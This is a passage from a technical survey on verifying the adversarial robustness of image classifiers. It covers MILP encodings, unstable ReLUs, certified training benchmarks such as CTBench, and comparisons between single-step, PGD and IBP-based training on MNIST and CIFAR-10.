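If s = 0, the first and third constraints force a to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes a ≤ z − l, which already holds because z is at least l. If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes a ≤ u, which also already holds. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, since its output is always z or always 0.

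Further linear constraints keep each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The solver searches this region for an input where some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if no solution exists, the network is robust on that image.

In the two-neuron tent network, the two binary variables have four combinations. Turning the right neuron on and the left one off forces x ≥ 0, turning the left on and the right off forces x ≤ 0, and the other two combinations leave only x = 0. Both neurons' constraints share the same x, so fixing their states narrows the range of x without the separate step that IBP needed.

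A solver rarely has to try every combination. It first lets each s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Eliminating s from the four constraints gives the triangle relaxation, so the solver starts with triangle bounds and splits on a binary variable only if those bounds are inconclusive. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues found that over 95% of images needed no splitting.

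The encoding requires values for l and u, and tighter values make verification much faster. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with interval arithmetic, the same calculation as IBP, and solve linear programs for tighter bounds only where the intervals don't determine whether a ReLU is active. Verifying an image from that network took 3.5 seconds on average. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

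### Why the number of ReLUs is a poor guide

Tjeng and colleagues' measurements suggest a more precise rule than the common claim that exact verification works only for small networks. The table gives averages per image for five of their networks, four on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and the last on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. "Undecided" is the share of test images for which the solver reached its limit of 1,200 seconds. Four of the networks come from certified training, three with a bound based on linear programming and one with a bound based on semidefinite programming, a more general kind of optimisation.

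| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Seconds | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, linear bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Small convolutional, PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 3.00% |
| Large convolutional, linear bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 | 0.01% |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 16.45% |
| Residual network on CIFAR-10, linear bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15.2 | 0.31% |

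The network with 500 ReLUs was the hardest to verify, because more than half of its ReLUs could be unstable. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture as the networks in the FGSM experiment. The PGD-trained one had over four times as many possibly unstable ReLUs as the other and took almost 40 times as long to verify.

The number of unstable ReLUs only partly explains verification time, since the residual network had the most and was still fast to verify. The solver also saves time when it can rule out wrong classes before the main search. It ruled out about seven of nine for the residual network but none for the 500-ReLU network. The residual network's speed is less impressive given that the network misclassified 72.93% of clean images.

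Training only against an attack does not explicitly limit the number of unstable ReLUs. The number of binary variables usually increases with the size of an attack-trained network, and the solver runs out of time. A large network can remain verifiable if its training keeps most ReLUs stable.

Removing small weights also made verification easier. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, then rescaled the rest. Clean error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The share of images with a known adversarial example hardly changed, from 14.36% to 15.03%. Most of the original network's undecided images therefore probably had no adversarial example, but the solver was too slow to prove it.

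### Training for stable ReLUs

If stable ReLUs make verification faster, training can reward them directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty to PGD training for this purpose. For each ReLU with input limits l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

When a ReLU is clearly stable, u and l have the same sign, so their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. When the ReLU is unstable, the product is negative, and the penalty rises towards 1 as the limits move further from zero. The penalty uses tanh as a smooth substitute for the product of the signs of u and l, which would identify stable ReLUs exactly but is flat almost everywhere and so provides no useful gradient for training.

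This method already combines an attack with interval bounds. It computes the classification loss on adversarial examples and uses interval arithmetic to bound the hidden neurons instead of the final margins. These bounds identify every unstable ReLU, but they are loose enough that training also penalises some stable ones.

Xiao and colleagues used the same small architecture and tried simpler measures before adding the stability penalty. They first added an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes many weights towards zero, and then set all weights with magnitude below 0.001 to zero. Next, they fixed ReLUs as off if they were on for fewer than 10% of training images, and as on if they were off for fewer than 10%. All the networks in the table were trained on MNIST at ε = 0.1, and each row keeps the measures from the rows above it.

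| Training | Clean | PGD | Verified | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 |
| Small weights removed | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 |
| ReLUs simplified | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 |

For the first network, Xiao and colleagues limited the solver to an hour per image and ran it on only 100 images because it was so slow. For the others, they limited it to 120 seconds per image and ran it on all 10,000.

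Verified accuracy rises from 19% in the top row to 94% in the bottom row, while accuracy under PGD stays within half a point. Attacks alone would therefore show almost no difference between these networks. The ℓ1 penalty accounts for most of the increase in verified accuracy. The stability penalty adds less than three points, but the solver runs 13 times as fast as on the network in the row above.

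The solver also finds adversarial examples, which set an upper limit on true robust accuracy. True robust accuracy was between 91.58% and 94.45% without the stability penalty, and between 94.33% and 94.38% with it. The penalty made robustness easier to prove but may not have increased it, which is good evidence that training can improve verifiability separately from robustness.

At larger radii and on CIFAR-10, the benefit comes with a larger tradeoff. In the next table, "Not refuted" is the solver's upper limit, the share of images for which it found no adversarial example in 120 seconds.

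| Data and ε | Stability penalty | Clean | PGD | Verified | Not refuted | Solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | No | 98.40% | 93.14% | 86.45% | 90.71% | 9.4 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Yes | 98.10% | 93.14% | 89.79% | 89.98% | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | No | 97.75% | 91.64% | 77.99% | 83.83% | 11.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Yes | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% | 81.70% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | No | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% | 50.23% | 21.8 |
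| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 47.79% | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% | 33.46% | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 22.74% | 22.3 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty nearly tripled verified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by ten percentage points. True robust accuracy was between 7% and 31% without the penalty and at most 23% with it, so the penalty may also have reduced true robustness. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one. If so, a penalty strong enough to make such a network verifiable will also remove unstable ReLUs it needs, as IBP training removed the weight v in the tent network.

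Network size still mattered with the penalty. Xiao and colleagues applied it to a larger, six-layer network on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Accuracy under PGD rose to 93.25%, but verified accuracy on the first 1,000 images was only 59.60%, because the solver timed out far more often.

### Why proofs succeeded at 0.1 but not at 0.3

Xiao and colleagues reached a verified accuracy of 19% at ε = 0.1 with plain PGD training, while Wong and colleagues reached almost 97% with either attack on the same architecture. Wong and colleagues don't mention an ℓ1 penalty or any other step to help the solver. The most likely reason for the difference is the training radius, which was 0.3 for Wong and colleagues and 0.1 for Xiao and colleagues.

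Xiao and colleagues' counts support this explanation. Without the stability penalty, their MNIST networks had on average 278 unstable ReLUs when trained and tested at 0.1, 198 at 0.2 and 161 at 0.3. A larger box normally makes more ReLUs unstable, so training at a larger radius must have stabilised many of them. A network trained at 0.3 should have even fewer unstable ReLUs when tested at 0.1. The explanation is still a guess, because these networks also had the ℓ1 penalty and the other measures, and Wong and colleagues may have allowed their solver more than an hour per image.

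Networks with this architecture can sometimes be verified at 0.3. Xiao and colleagues proved 78% of images robust at that radius without the stability penalty, allowing two minutes per image. For networks trained on a bound, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each test image was robust at 0.3, and even at 0.4. The FGSM- and PGD-trained networks were probably too hard to verify at 0.3 because nothing in their training kept the verification problem small.

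The missing proofs matter because PGD becomes less reliable as ε grows. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact verification on networks of this architecture trained on a bound. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. It mostly failed on images whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore appear robust under PGD if its adversarial examples lie just inside the allowed radius.

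The discrepancy is larger still for the PGD-trained networks of Xiao and colleagues. At ε = 0.3, the network with the stability penalty scored 92.05% under 40-step PGD, but its true robust accuracy was at most 81.70%. The RS-FGSM network's 88.77% at the same radius could also be too high. Wong and colleagues used a stronger attack, with ten restarts, so it probably missed fewer adversarial examples, but the attack alone can't show how many it missed.

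The 88.77% figure is below the 91.95% that Gowal and colleagues verified for IBP training at the same radius. Since 88.77% is an upper limit on true robust accuracy and 91.95% is a lower limit, the IBP-trained network is certainly more robust at that radius. The two studies used different training set-ups, so the difference may not be due to the objective alone.

### What the proofs settle about masking

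The result at ε = 0.1 refutes the claim that robustness from FGSM training is always gradient masking. The MILP solver doesn't use the gradient of the loss, so masking can't affect its result. A masked network would score well under PGD and badly under the verifier. The RS-FGSM network scored 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% under the verifier, so no attack at that radius can bring its accuracy below 96.8%. This supports Wong and colleagues' side of the dispute with Vivek and Babu more strongly than any attack result could.

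One counterexample disproves the claim that FGSM training is always unsafe, but it doesn't show that the method is usually safe. The table gives a single verified figure for each method and doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. The proofs also cover only perturbations up to 0.1, a third of the maximum size used in training. If the network had learned to mask its vulnerability to perturbations near that maximum, verification at 0.1 would not reveal it.

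MNIST is also an unusually easy test. Most of its pixels are close to either 0 or 1, so rounding each pixel to the nearer value before classification would undo almost any perturbation of 0.1. Rounding would not work this way on colour photographs. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even the best networks in the single-step experiments misclassify about half of the attacked images, and single-step training is close to collapse.

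Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many researchers trust PGD training partly because others have verified small networks trained with it. The MNIST proofs give FGSM training the same kind of support, but whether that support extends to larger networks is a matter of judgement. A verifier may be able to confirm only a small part of a network's measured robustness. Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained without the stability penalty was 31.28% accurate under PGD at 8/255, but the solver proved only 7.09%, even though training had included the ℓ1 penalty and the other measures to help the solver. CTBench, a later benchmark of certified training, reports verified accuracies for larger networks on MNIST and on harder datasets.

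## The CTBench benchmark: how large the verified gap is

Exact verification succeeds on some small MNIST networks trained with an attack, but much less often on larger networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compares two attack-based training methods with six certified ones on a network of over ten million parameters. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best certified method achieved 64.41% verified accuracy. For a network trained with PGD, the verifier did not prove robustness on any of the images tried, although the network classified 72.41% of test images correctly under AutoAttack.

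### One network and one set of rules

Papers on certified training had usually compared new methods with published figures for older ones, which came from different verifiers, time limits and tuning efforts. Mao and colleagues put all the methods into one code base, CTBench, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (a rescaling of each neuron's values), and searched for good settings for each method. In the one case where they tried to separate the effect of the new code from that of tuning, IBP training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, tuning mattered more. Earlier work had reported 93.10% verified accuracy. The old settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuned settings gave 93.80%.

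CTBench used every method to train the same architecture, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and fully connected layers. To count the images it could prove robust, it tried IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, which adds a linear relaxation to the interval bounds, and finally MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier limited to 1,000 seconds per image. It measured empirical accuracy with AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks. On the networks from certified training, it combined PGD with MN-BaB's search for counterexamples, which is about as strong as AutoAttack, according to the paper.

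The table covers PGD and three of the certified methods: IBP, its small-box variant SABR, and MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of an attack loss and the IBP loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy, in percent.

| Data and ε | PGD | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 / ≈0 | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.47 / 98.40 | 99.18 / 98.44 / 98.37 |
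| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 94.46 / 93.68 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 21.16 / 20.96 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

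On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with MTL-IBP instead of PGD lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points and accuracy under attack by about 5, but raises verified accuracy by 64 points. On MNIST at 0.1, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack each fall by less than a point. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy falls by nearly 11 points, from only 47%.

The true robust accuracy of the certified networks is also known to within a narrow range. For the IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it lies between 55.99% and 56.10%, a difference of 11 images in 10,000. For MTL-IBP the range is 3.28 points wide, and for PGD it runs from about zero to 72.41%. The choice of verifier hardly affects the certified results. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with a second branch-and-bound verifier on CIFAR-10, their results differed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

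### What "about zero" rests on

For the PGD entries, Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on only the first ten test images in each setting, and it proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds. If a network's verified accuracy were p, the chance of ten failures in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 26%. At 95% confidence, ten failures therefore rule out only verified accuracies above that level.

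Ten images are enough to establish the gap on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where certified networks reach 56% or more. On TinyImageNet, the IBP network's 19.82% is below 26%, so ten images are too few to show that IBP training beats PGD training at all. The fifty failures across the five settings would put the average below 6% if the attempts were independent, but the two MNIST networks were tested on the same ten digits and the two CIFAR-10 networks on the same ten photographs.

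A larger sample would have been feasible. Excluding success rates above 1% takes 299 attempts with no successes. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack would quickly remove about a quarter of those images, and the rest would take about 60 hours if every one ran to the time limit. By comparison, the proofs for the MTL-IBP network took 75 hours. Verifying the PGD network on all 10,000 images, however, could take 84 days.

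The entries count proofs found within a time limit, so the PGD network could be robust but hard to verify, like the tent with v = 1, or vulnerable, like the tent with v = 2. The AutoAttack results make it unlikely that most of the 72.41% are vulnerable, but no proof rules this out.

### Single-step networks under a complete verifier

CTBench has no FGSM baseline, so any estimate for FGSM training based on its results must be inferred from multi-step training. PGD training used eight attack steps on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and ten at 8/255. TinyImageNet may be an exception, because the default attack there takes one step from each of three random starts. If the PGD baseline used that default, it was close to RS-FGSM training with restarts.

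*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence from running a complete verifier on networks of several sizes trained with single-step attacks. The networks were trained for 200 epochs using the random-start method of Wong and colleagues plus the GradAlign penalty. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound program that computes its bounds on graphics processors. It had a limit of 300 seconds for each of the first 1,000 test images. The PGD attack took 100 steps from each of 100 random starts. "Unstable" is the share of ReLUs that, according to the verifier's bounds, could be either on or off within the box.

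| Data and ε | Network | Clean | PGD | Verified | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ConvBig, 7 layers | 99.29% | 97.14% | 0.10% | 31.27% |
| SVHN, 2/255 | ConvBig | 89.71% | 75.74% | 16.70% | 10.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-B, 4 layers | 79.95% | 62.23% | 37.40% | 15.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ResNet-4B, 11 layers | 76.69% | 60.14% | 0.80% | 19.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ConvBig | 84.90% | 68.10% | 1.30% | 17.75% |
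| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ConvHuge, 7 wide layers | 90.68% | 73.57% | out of memory | – |

The results for ConvBig and ResNet-4B, which come from samples a hundred times larger, support "about zero" as an estimate of verified accuracy for single-step networks on CIFAR-10. But the four-layer CNN-B reached 37.40%, so verified accuracy after single-step training depends heavily on the network.

The most surprising result is on MNIST, where the verifier proved one image in 1,000 robust at ε = 0.1. Wong and colleagues verified 96.8% at the same radius for a small RS-FGSM network. Their network had two convolutional layers and was trained at ε = 0.3, so either its smaller size or its larger training radius could explain the difference. CTBench suggests that a larger training radius alone is not enough. For the MNIST tests at ε = 0.1, it trained every network at ε = 0.2 with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights,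 and the verifier still failed on all ten images for the PGD network.

The average verification time for ResNet-4B was 46 seconds, far below the limit, because the verifier stopped early on images where its first bounds were too loose to be useful. A low average therefore does not mean that a network was easy to verify. ConvHuge, with 17.2 million parameters, did not fit into 48 GB of memory. An image can thus lack a proof because the verifier reached its time limit, ran out of memory or stopped early.

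Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, repeated several of these fast adversarial training (FAT) baselines. They obtained 36.70% verified accuracy for CNN-B and 0.20% for ConvHuge. Their 1.50% for ConvBig on CIFAR-10 is weaker confirmation, because the unstable share and average time in that row match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit.

They also trained CNN-B with certified methods at the same radius, which gives the fairest available comparison of the two approaches.

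| Training of CNN-B, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Clean | PGD | Verified | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.70% | 16.74% |
| IBP | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% | 1.45% |
| MTL-IBP | 71.52% | 62.01% | 57.00% | 7.43% |

The adversarial and MTL-IBP networks differ by one point in accuracy under attack but by 20 points in verified accuracy. The verified gap on a four-layer network is thus 13 to 20 points, depending on the certified method. On networks of seven layers or more, the gap is nearly as large as the certified network's verified accuracy.

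### Unstable neurons and loose bounds

To find out why certified networks are easier to verify, Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable ReLUs in each network. They fed each network 50 random perturbations of an image and counted the ReLUs that switched between on and off. Random perturbations can miss a switch, so this gives a lower bound on the true share, while the ranges from IBP give an upper bound. The table shows both bounds for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, next to the shares of images that IBP alone and the full verifier could each prove robust.

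| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Proved by IBP alone | Proved by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 64.41% |

All three shares are far below the 16 to 20% that Chen and colleagues found in single-step networks on CIFAR-10, though the architectures differ. On MNIST at 0.1, where the architecture was the same, IBP training left a third as many unstable ReLUs as EDAC, a stronger method related to PGD training. That difference matters a great deal because each unstable ReLU can double the verifier's search.

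The last row shows that a network can be verifiable even when its IBP bounds are very loose. For the MTL-IBP network, IBP alone verifies fewer than 1% of images and the slightly tighter CROWN-IBP bound verifies 23.31%, but branch-and-bound raises the total to the highest in the table. Branch-and-bound can apparently make up for the poor starting bounds because there are so few ReLUs to split.

Measurements of tightness, which is close to 1 when IBP bounds are nearly exact, support the same conclusion. At small radii, Mao and colleagues found that certified networks with lower tightness always had higher verified accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to zero. At larger radii, all certified networks had much higher tightness, and it no longer predicted which would do best. They did not publish tightness for PGD training, but the 2023 study by Mao, Müller and colleagues found far looser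 bounds after PGD training than after IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Loose bounds may therefore explain more of the gap at 8/255, while the number of unstable ReLUs is the better explanation at 2/255.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing half of the ReLUs in the trained single-step networks with linear functions a·z + b, then fine-tuning the networks, including a and b. A linear function has no on and off states, so the verifier never has to split it. In one version they replaced randomly chosen ReLUs, and in the other they replaced ReLUs that were unstable for many images and had little effect on the output.

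On MNIST, random replacement raised ConvBig's verified accuracy from 0.10% to 12.00%, and targeted replacement raised it to 82.30%. On CIFAR-10, random replacement raised it from 1.30% to 3.90%, and targeted replacement to 39.12%. Both versions removed the same number of ReLUs, so the benefit came mainly from removing the unstable ones. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 97.14% to 92.73% on MNIST, but from 68.10% to 47.73% on CIFAR-10. A network on CIFAR-10 seems to need many of its unstable ReLUs, as Xiao and colleagues had suspected.

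Besides the number of unstable ReLUs, the networks differ in how fast their outputs can change. Han and Kim estimated CNN-B's local Lipschitz constant, the greatest such rate within the box, at 65.95 after adversarial training and 20.82 after certified training. When outputs can change faster, an unstable ReLU can add more error to a bound, so two networks with equal numbers of unstable ReLUs may still differ in how hard they are to verify.

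### Certified networks under attack at large radii

Certified training gives up little or no robustness against attacks at the larger radii in CTBench. On MNIST at 0.3, the IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP networks kept 94.30 to 94.55% accuracy under attack, and the PGD network kept 93.83%. MTL-IBP and PGD are about equally robust there, but only MTL-IBP's robustness has been proved. The verifier proved 93.90% accuracy for the MTL-IBP network, which is higher than the PGD network's accuracy under attack, but only by seven images. Over three training runs, MTL-IBP's proven accuracy averaged 93.82%.

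On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 36.11% for SABR and 35.93% for PGD. Verification puts SABR's true robust accuracy between 35.34% and 36.11%. PGD's can't exceed 35.93%, so it is at most 0.6 points higher than SABR's. However, SABR's clean accuracy is 52.71%, 26 points below PGD's.

PGD is a weak baseline in this comparison. EDAC reached 42.48% under attack with the same architecture, and PGD training with weight averaging reached about 50% on the 18-layer network of Pan and Yao. Certified training matches plain PGD on CNN7, except at 2/255, but it does not match the best adversarial training.

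### Is FGSM cheaper than IBP?

Mao and colleagues measure the compute for a training step in units of T, the compute needed for one forward and backward pass on a batch of unperturbed images. Training with an M-step attack takes M passes to find the perturbation and one more to update the weights, for a total of (M + 1)T. IBP passes a lower and an upper bound through the network, which takes about 2T.

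| Method | Cost of one training step |
|---|---|
| Standard training | T |
| FGSM | 2T |
| IBP | 2T |
| MTL-IBP with a one-step attack | 3T |
| PGD-10 | 11T |

Setting M = 1 in the formula gives the FGSM entry. By this count, FGSM takes at least as much compute as IBP, and adding the GradAlign penalty would increase the compute it needs.

In measured time, IBP training is faster than PGD training, but by less than expected from the count. CTBench used three random starts for its attacks, so ten-step PGD training should take 31T per step, over 15 times as long as IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it took only about 6 times as long, so IBP training evidently has overheads that the count leaves out. The next table gives times in hours. Only times within a row are comparable, because CTBench used different graphics processors for different rows.

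| Data and ε | PGD training | IBP training | MTL-IBP training | IBP proofs | MTL-IBP proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 9 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 10 | 36 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28 | 19 | 42 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

FGSM training can still be faster overall because it needs fewer passes through the data. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, and Pan and Yao for 100. Certified training needs more epochs because it raises the radius slowly. CTBench used 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255. If each step takes the same time, 240 epochs take eight times as long as 30.

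This difference used to be larger. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier certified methods needed 2,000 to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. They measured 0.39 hours for single-step training of CNN-B and 16.26 hours for a certified method from 2020, over 40 times as long. Han and Kim used a later, shorter schedule for IBP training. On the same architecture, they needed 77 minutes for IBP and 183 for MTL-IBP. By these figures, IBP would take about three times as long as single-step training, though the two papers may have used different hardware.

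Proving a network robust often takes longer than training it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, proofs for the IBP network took 11 times as long as training. Much of that time could be skipped, because the quick IBP bounds alone proved 54.22% of images robust, and the long search added less than 2 percentage points. MTL-IBP does need the search. For a single-step network of the same size, even 84 days of computation might prove almost no images robust.

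### Whole trade-off curves instead of single points

Each CTBench entry is one network, chosen mainly for its verified accuracy. Every certified method has settings that trade clean accuracy against verified accuracy, so different settings could change the size of the gap and the ranking of the methods. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations where no other configuration improves one accuracy without lowering the other. They tried 300 configurations per method and benchmark, using bounds that are quick to compute during the search and α,β-CROWN for the final figures.

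Their search often found networks that beat CTBench's on both measures. The table compares clean and verified accuracy for selected configurations.

| Data and ε | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
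| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

In the new figures, SABR reaches about 27% verified accuracy on TinyImageNet while losing less than 5 points of clean accuracy compared with CTBench's PGD network, whereas MTL-IBP had seemed to need a loss of 11 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, better tuning hardly raised verified accuracy, and even plain IBP from 2018 contributed to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled at larger radii.

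The absolute figures are probably too high because this search, like CTBench, chose settings by their results on the test set, which inflates those results. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images at 2/255, every front was worse, though some of that drop may come from having fewer images left for training. The inflation is far too small to explain a verified gap of over 50 points.

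The curves also stop short of adversarial training. SABR and MTL-IBP can both become pure attack training at extreme settings, but the search excluded networks with verified accuracy below 40% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CTBench covers part of this missing range. As Mao and colleagues reduced the weight of the bound in SABR and MTL-IBP, clean and verified accuracy rose together at first, but then verified accuracy fell steeply while clean accuracy kept rising. These studies don't show how much bound loss a single-step network would need to avoid that fall.

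Kaulen and colleagues also found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the fronts unchanged. At 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. When the verifier can settle an image for a certified network, it usually does so early. This gives little reason to expect that longer limits would help with PGD networks, though it doesn't rule that out.

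### A claim that PGD training verifies better

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report the opposite result. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and verified them at radii from 0.001 to 0.008 (close to 2/255). Each figure comes from 512 random test images.

| Training | ε = 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| IBP | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
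| PGD | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

They conclude that IBP training suits simple data such as MNIST, while PGD training verifies better on complex data such as CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't support this, because the PGD network was trained at 8/255 and the IBP network at only 2/255. A larger training radius alone could make a network's output less sensitive to changes in its input and its robustness easier to prove. The IBP network also did no better at any radius than the network with standard training, which suggests that its training failed.

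The figures are hard to accept as verified accuracies. Verified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the PGD network would need a clean accuracy of at least 94%. CNN7, with over ten million parameters, reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 78.71% with PGD training at 8/255. The networks in *Veriphi* have about 191,000 parameters and no convolutional layers. The percentages may instead count images whose predicted class, right or wrong, provably doesn't change, but Deshmukh and colleagues don't report the clean accuracies that would settle this.

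In their MNIST results, the verified share for the IBP network rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, which is impossible. A network that is robust at 0.08 is also robust at 0.01, because the larger box contains the smaller one, so the share can't rise as ε grows. Sampling error with 512 images is about two points, too small to explain a rise of 60. The text also gives training radii of 1/255 for IBP and 2/255 for PGD, but the names of the released MNIST models give radii from 0.01 to 0.20.

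Deshmukh and colleagues attribute IBP's failure to the number of inputs, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that they can't separate this from the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images. CTBench's IBP network has the same 3,072 inputs and a verified accuracy of 55.99% at 2/255. Its TinyImageNet network has 12,288 inputs and still reaches 19.82%.

A weaker version of the claim must still be true. As ε shrinks towards zero, fewer ReLUs are unstable, the bounds become tight, and verified accuracy approaches clean accuracy. PGD and single-step networks have higher clean accuracy than IBP networks, so below some radius they must also have higher verified accuracy. For CNN-B on CIFAR-10, that radius is below 2/255, because at 2/255 IBP training still gives higher verified accuracy (49.50% compared with 36.70%).

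## MTL-IBP and its relatives: a single-step attack combined with a bound

The highest verified accuracies in CTBench come from methods that train on both an attack and a bound, and the attack is often a single gradient step. MTL-IBP mixes an attack loss with the IBP loss, and De Palma and colleagues used randomly started FGSM as the attack in every setting except CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Without the bound, FGSM training rarely produces large networks that verifiers can prove robust.

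MTL-IBP and its relatives combine IBP with a single-step attack because training with IBP alone lowers clean accuracy so much. As in the two-neuron tent network, the IBP loss penalises weights that loosen the bound, even when classifying clean images correctly requires them.

Methods that stayed close to adversarial training had the opposite weakness. COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) runs its attacks on bounded regions inside the network instead of on the input. In results De Palma and colleagues collected from the literature, COLT reached 60.5% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 56.18% for IBP. At 8/255, COLT reached only 27.5%, while IBP reached 34.97%. A loss with an adjustable balance between attack and bound might do well at both radii.

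### Tighter bounds often train worse

Training on a tighter bound often lowers verified accuracy in practice, even though it would penalise fewer harmless weights. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2022) examines why. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) summarises its explanation, tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. The loss can also be more sensitive to the weights, so the gradient at the current weights is a poor guide to the effect of a whole update.

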